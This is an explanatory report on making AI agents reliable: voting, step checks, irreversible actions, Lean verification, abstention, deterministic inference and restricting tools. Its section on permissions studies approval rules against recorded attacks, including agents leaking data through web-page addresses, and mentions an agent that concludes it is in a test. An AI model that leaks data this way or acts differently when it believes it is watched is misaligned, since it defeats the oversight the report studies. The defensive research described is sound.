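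The benefit of voting therefore depends on how a model's errors are spread across questions. A model that always solves the same 85% of questions gains nothing from voting, while one with an 80% chance of answering each two-option question correctly reaches 94% with five votes and overtakes the first. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) reports such a reversal in its experiments.

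Five runs use five times as much computation as one, though they add little delay if run in parallel. For agents, the extra computation may bring almost no benefit. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that voting on agents' final answers added at most two percentage points, because an early wrong action often commits an agent to the wrong path.

### Correcting errors during a task

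An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 100-step task without an error only 37% of the time. Suppose a check after each step catches nine in ten errors, and the agent always corrects them on a second try. The error rate per step drops from 1% to 0.1%, and the agent finishes a 100-step task without an error about 90% of the time and a 1,000-step task 37% of the time. The checks let it handle tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

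Checking every step adds 100 checks and, on average, about one repeated step. If a check takes as much work as a step, the total work roughly doubles. Checking less often reduces this work but limits how soon the agent can correct an error, much as limited bandwidth does in a feedback loop.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, combined small steps with voting. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, received the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned one move and the resulting position. For each move, the system sampled answers until one led every other by three votes.

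If the right answer has probability $p$ and competes with a single wrong one, a required lead of $k$ votes over $s$ steps gives the whole task a success rate of

$$\left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}.$$

With one error per 1,000 answers, the chance of finishing all the moves correctly is practically zero without voting and 99.9% with a three-vote lead. If the error rate is 1%, a three-vote lead gives only a 34% chance, but a four-vote lead gives 99%. A small increase in computation can therefore make success much more likely, provided that the errors are independent.

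The system solved the puzzle without an error. It discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted because these often contained wrong moves. This reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong, but one step still took 18 rounds of voting.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, and the model's most likely answer was nearly always the right move. In a preliminary test of 10,000 steps, two independent runs never failed on the same step. The method also depends on small steps. If each call has to produce several moves, two calls rarely agree on the whole sequence, and the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call. The narrow roles also reduce flexibility, since a model that sees only one position and one rule is unlikely to notice a bad plan.

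### When an agent can't undo a step

The proposed moves in the puzzle were only text until the vote selected one. Many agents change their environment as they work, and Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging many attempts is impractical when nobody can reset the situation between them.

If ten of the 100 steps have effects the agent can't undo, and the checks come after the steps, the chance of finishing without an error falls from 90% to about 83%. A check before the agent acts would avoid this loss if the mistake is already visible in the proposed action. A wrong account number might be visible, but a customer's reaction to an email isn't.

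Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for restoring exactly the state that existed before an agent acted. Someone must have recorded that state in full. The agent must have the authority to write it back without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. Deleting a sent message fails the last requirement, because the recipient may already have read it. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 agent tools and provisionally placed 115, or 21%, in the least recoverable class.

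Restoring a backup can create a new error. In tests, restoring a whole file to its saved version also erased changes someone else had made after the agent's edit. Merging the versions preserved both people's work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits for a person to resolve.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) observes that developers can always roll back an agent's context by deleting the latest text, but can only partly roll back the outside world. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores both the context and a controlled environment to an earlier checkpoint, then lets the agent try again with information from the failed attempt. Payments and deletions outside such an environment are harder to reverse. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed agents that run continuously and found that rollback was the rarest capability, and that the ability to undo external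 effects was even rarer.

### Outputs that a computer can verify

A system can search erratically and still give users results they can trust if a dependable test exists. If one attempt in 100 is correct, voting would be useless, but 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of including a correct one, and a perfect test would find it.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is an extreme example of this. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude. Few people expected a proof so soon. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as a possible date for an AI-assisted proof. A group of forecasters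 with strong records had put the chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year at 10%.

Accepting the proof took about a day. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it against four criteria:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. Experts had already examined this statement, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
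- The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people confirmed this.
- The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

None of these tests requires anyone to understand the proof or know how Claude found it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran his own checks successfully while his readable account was still incomplete. His 265-page draft of November 22 reduced the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it did not prove outright.

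The checker guarantees only what the formal statement expresses. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains why AI-written Lean code needs further tests before anyone relies on it. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), it discusses 290 mathematical results that OpenAI released with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader who saw that the code compiled might still have concluded that the main theorem had been checked.

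Proof checkers can have bugs too. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a spike in newly discovered bugs that year, after AI models became good at finding them. He responded by building a checker with its own formal proof of soundness, and the community used it to check Alpöge's proof.

Most tasks have no comparable test, because nobody can state in full what would count as success. A program can check the length of a marketing speech but not whether it will persuade its audience. Whether a medical treatment was the right choice depends on facts about the patient that may not be known for months. Software falls in between, because unit tests take little effort but cover only the cases someone thought to include, while a formal proof of correctness needs a complete specification.

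A slightly unreliable test can undo much of the benefit. If one answer in 100 is correct and the test accepts every correct answer but also 1% of wrong ones, about half the answers it accepts are wrong. The test has to be more accurate when correct answers are rarer.

### Declining some tasks

A system can also lower its error rate by declining tasks it is likely to fail. This reduces its coverage, the share of tasks it attempts, and someone else has to do the rest. One simple rule is to answer only when several runs agree. The table shows the effect of different agreement thresholds on two-option questions, with five independent runs per question.

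| Answer only if | Coverage, single-run success 80% | Errors among answers | Coverage, single-run success 40% | Errors among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least 3 runs agree | 100% | 5.8% | 100% | 68% |
| at least 4 runs agree | 74% | 0.9% | 42% | 79% |
| all 5 runs agree | 33% | 0.1% | 9% | 88% |

A stricter threshold lowers coverage. It also raises accuracy when the right answer is the more common one, but lowers it when a wrong answer is more common.

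Both patterns appear in Bahuguna's data. With voting, the Qwen model answered 31.8% of the 151 main test questions correctly, and 51.2% of the 43 questions with the highest agreement. Answering only those 43 would have raised its accuracy but left 72% of the questions unanswered. The Llama model was right on only three of its 21 highest-agreement questions, or 14%, compared with 30.5% overall. The same rule would therefore have lowered Llama's accuracy on the questions it answered, although 21 questions are too few for a precise estimate.

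The probability that a model assigns to its final answer doesn't solve this problem. Bahuguna examined runs in which the Qwen model chose a different option from its most common answer. In a typical run of this kind, the model still gave the chosen letter a probability hundreds of millions of times that of the next most likely letter. The model's reasoning had already settled the choice by the time it wrote the letter, so the probability didn't indicate that another run would end differently.

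For agents, answering only when repeated runs agree has improved accuracy more than voting across runs. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, this filter raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points, compared with 0 to 2 for voting. But 61% of the Claude model's errors in that study were the same on every run, so no agreement threshold can catch them. The filter also requires several runs of every task, including those the agent then declines.

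### Making reruns identical

Identical prompts often give different answers even at a temperature of zero, where a language model always picks the most likely token.

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of operations can change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server running a language model processes many users' requests together, in a batch whose size depends on traffic. The chip splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) attributes most of the variation to this, rather than to thousands of parallel processors finishing at random times, as people often assume. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can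 change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word.

The lab asked a large Qwen model to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens" and eight as "New York City". When the lab replaced the routines that add numbers during the model's computation with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

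The fix slowed the model down. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement. The slowdown can be much greater on large servers. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that deterministic routines can cut the number of requests a server handles by up to 74%. Its alternative keeps the fast routines for most operations but pads every batch to the same size while the model writes its answer. In one comparison, a single step took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with the deterministic routines and 32.6 with padding.

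A setting labeled "deterministic" may not control every source of variation. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested deterministic modes in two widely used programs for running language models. With a Llama model, most configurations gave exactly the same numbers however the server divided up the work, but with a Gemma model, all four configurations showed differences in every kind of test. Qin and colleagues also built a system with a formal proof that the server's scheduling and memory management can't change a model's output, and it passed all 5,488 of their comparisons. Their definition of determinism doesn't cover whether the output is correct.

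Making reruns identical improves consistency and helps developers reproduce failures, but it doesn't make the answer to a new question easier to predict. Agent B from earlier solves any task with probability 0.8. If its developers hold every source of randomness fixed, it will either always solve a given task or always fail it. An observer who has run a task once can then forecast the next run perfectly, but for a task nobody has tried, the best forecast is still 0.8, with the same expected Brier score of 0.16. A reworded prompt is also a new input, so determinism doesn't make the agent robust to rewording.

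Determinism also prevents a developer from correcting an error by rerunning the same request, because the error recurs. To retry or take a majority vote over several outputs, the developer must vary the prompt or the random seed.

### Fewer tools and permissions

Restricting what an agent can do lets an observer rule out actions without understanding how the agent makes decisions. An agent without internet access can't send code to a real software project, whether or not it concludes that it is in a test. Rabanser and colleagues' results for airline customer service agents suggest that limiting an agent's choices may also make it more robust to rewording.

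Waghmare and Sufi tested a less drastic restriction, requiring a person's approval for some of the agent's actions. Under their rule, once the agent has read data in a session, it needs approval to use any tool that can send information outside, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied this rule to recordings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at work and compared it with a simpler one that requires approval before every change to data.

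| Rule | Successful attacks in which the rule would have stopped the agent for approval | Approval requests in 1,209 ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before every change | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Also track what the agent has read | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |

The second rule covered eleven more attacks, with nine more requests to a person. It covered those eleven only because it treated retrieving a web page as a possible leak, since an agent can send out information in the page's address. The recordings contain 47 successful attacks, and the 29 counted here are those that Waghmare and Sufi could link to a particular action. They didn't rerun the agent, so the figures don't show whether a person would have refused the request or what the agent would have tried next.

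Both rules trigger an approval request about 1.6 times per ordinary run. Each request delays the work, and people who see many harmless ones may stop reading them carefully. A stricter policy could limit agents to tools that only read data. That would leave 333 of the 536 tools (62%) by Waghmare and Sufi's draft ratings, but agents couldn't book a flight or repair a file.

Deciding which tools to restrict is also a matter of judgment. Sufi later reviewed 148 of the ratings with an AI system's help and agreed with only 75. In 67 cases he chose a less recoverable class, partly because he made different assumptions about who might see a change before someone reversed it.

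### Combining fast and slow parts

Checking everything carefully takes a lot of computation, so developers often use a fast component for most cases and a slower one when needed. This works well when an easily computed signal shows where the fast component might be wrong.

*LLM-42* (2026) found that one request for deterministic output in a batch of eleven cut the whole batch's speed by 56%, because every request then had to use slower deterministic routines. It proposes generating text quickly and then verifying it with a slower, repeatable computation. *MarginGate* (2026) verifies only the tokens where the leading candidates are nearly tied, because rounding differences are tiny and rarely change the choice anywhere else.

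Wrong answers are harder to detect. Bahuguna tried a two-stage method that drew eight answers and accepted the most common one if at least six agreed. Otherwise, it took a full vote of 64 answers. Compared with always taking the full vote, the method used 63% as many samples for the Qwen model and 71% as many for the Llama model, with almost no change in accuracy. This saved computation but didn't make the answers more reliable. If at least six of the first eight answers shared the same mistake, the method accepted it without taking the full vote.

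A simple layer can avoid this problem if it checks every action. The last line of the valve program does this by keeping each setting between 0 and 100. The limit adds almost no delay and guarantees the range, but it blocks a setting of 105 on the rare occasion when that would be best. The layer guarantees only the property its designers chose, so a setting of 60 can still be a serious mistake.

### Which choices move the frontier

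Raising an abstention threshold or removing a tool that an agent sometimes needs only moves a system along the frontier between capability and predictability. The system makes fewer errors or has fewer possible actions, but it also completes fewer tasks. A better confidence signal moves the frontier itself, because the system can decline more of the tasks it would fail without declining more of those it would complete. A system with a tool that its job never requires is below the frontier, because removing the tool would leave it with fewer possible actions and it would still complete as many tasks.

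Voting can improve both accuracy and consistency when the right answer is the most common one, but it uses more computation. Whether it moves the frontier at a fixed budget depends on what the same money could achieve if spent another way. In Meyerson and colleagues' puzzle, the reasoning model o3-mini made the fewest errors per step, but they projected that the cheaper GPT-4.1 mini with voting would reach the same 95% chance of success for far less money. Voting therefore moved the frontier for tasks that divide into small, independent steps. When the most common answer is wrong, voting makes answers more consistent but less accurate.

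Verification eases the tradeoff between capability and predictability most where a reliable test exists, because developers can then use a more capable but less predictable search without accepting more wrong results. Being able to undo actions also helps, because an agent can then recover from mistakes that would otherwise be permanent. Broad alignment training helps too when its effects carry over to situations outside the training data.

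Early methods for deterministic inference gave up speed for repeatability. Zhao and colleagues later raised the number of requests a server could handle by 15% to 324% over those methods, with the same repeatability on a given hardware and software setup. Their system was still slower than ordinary inference, but the improvement shows that much of the original slowdown came from the earlier methods rather than from determinism itself.
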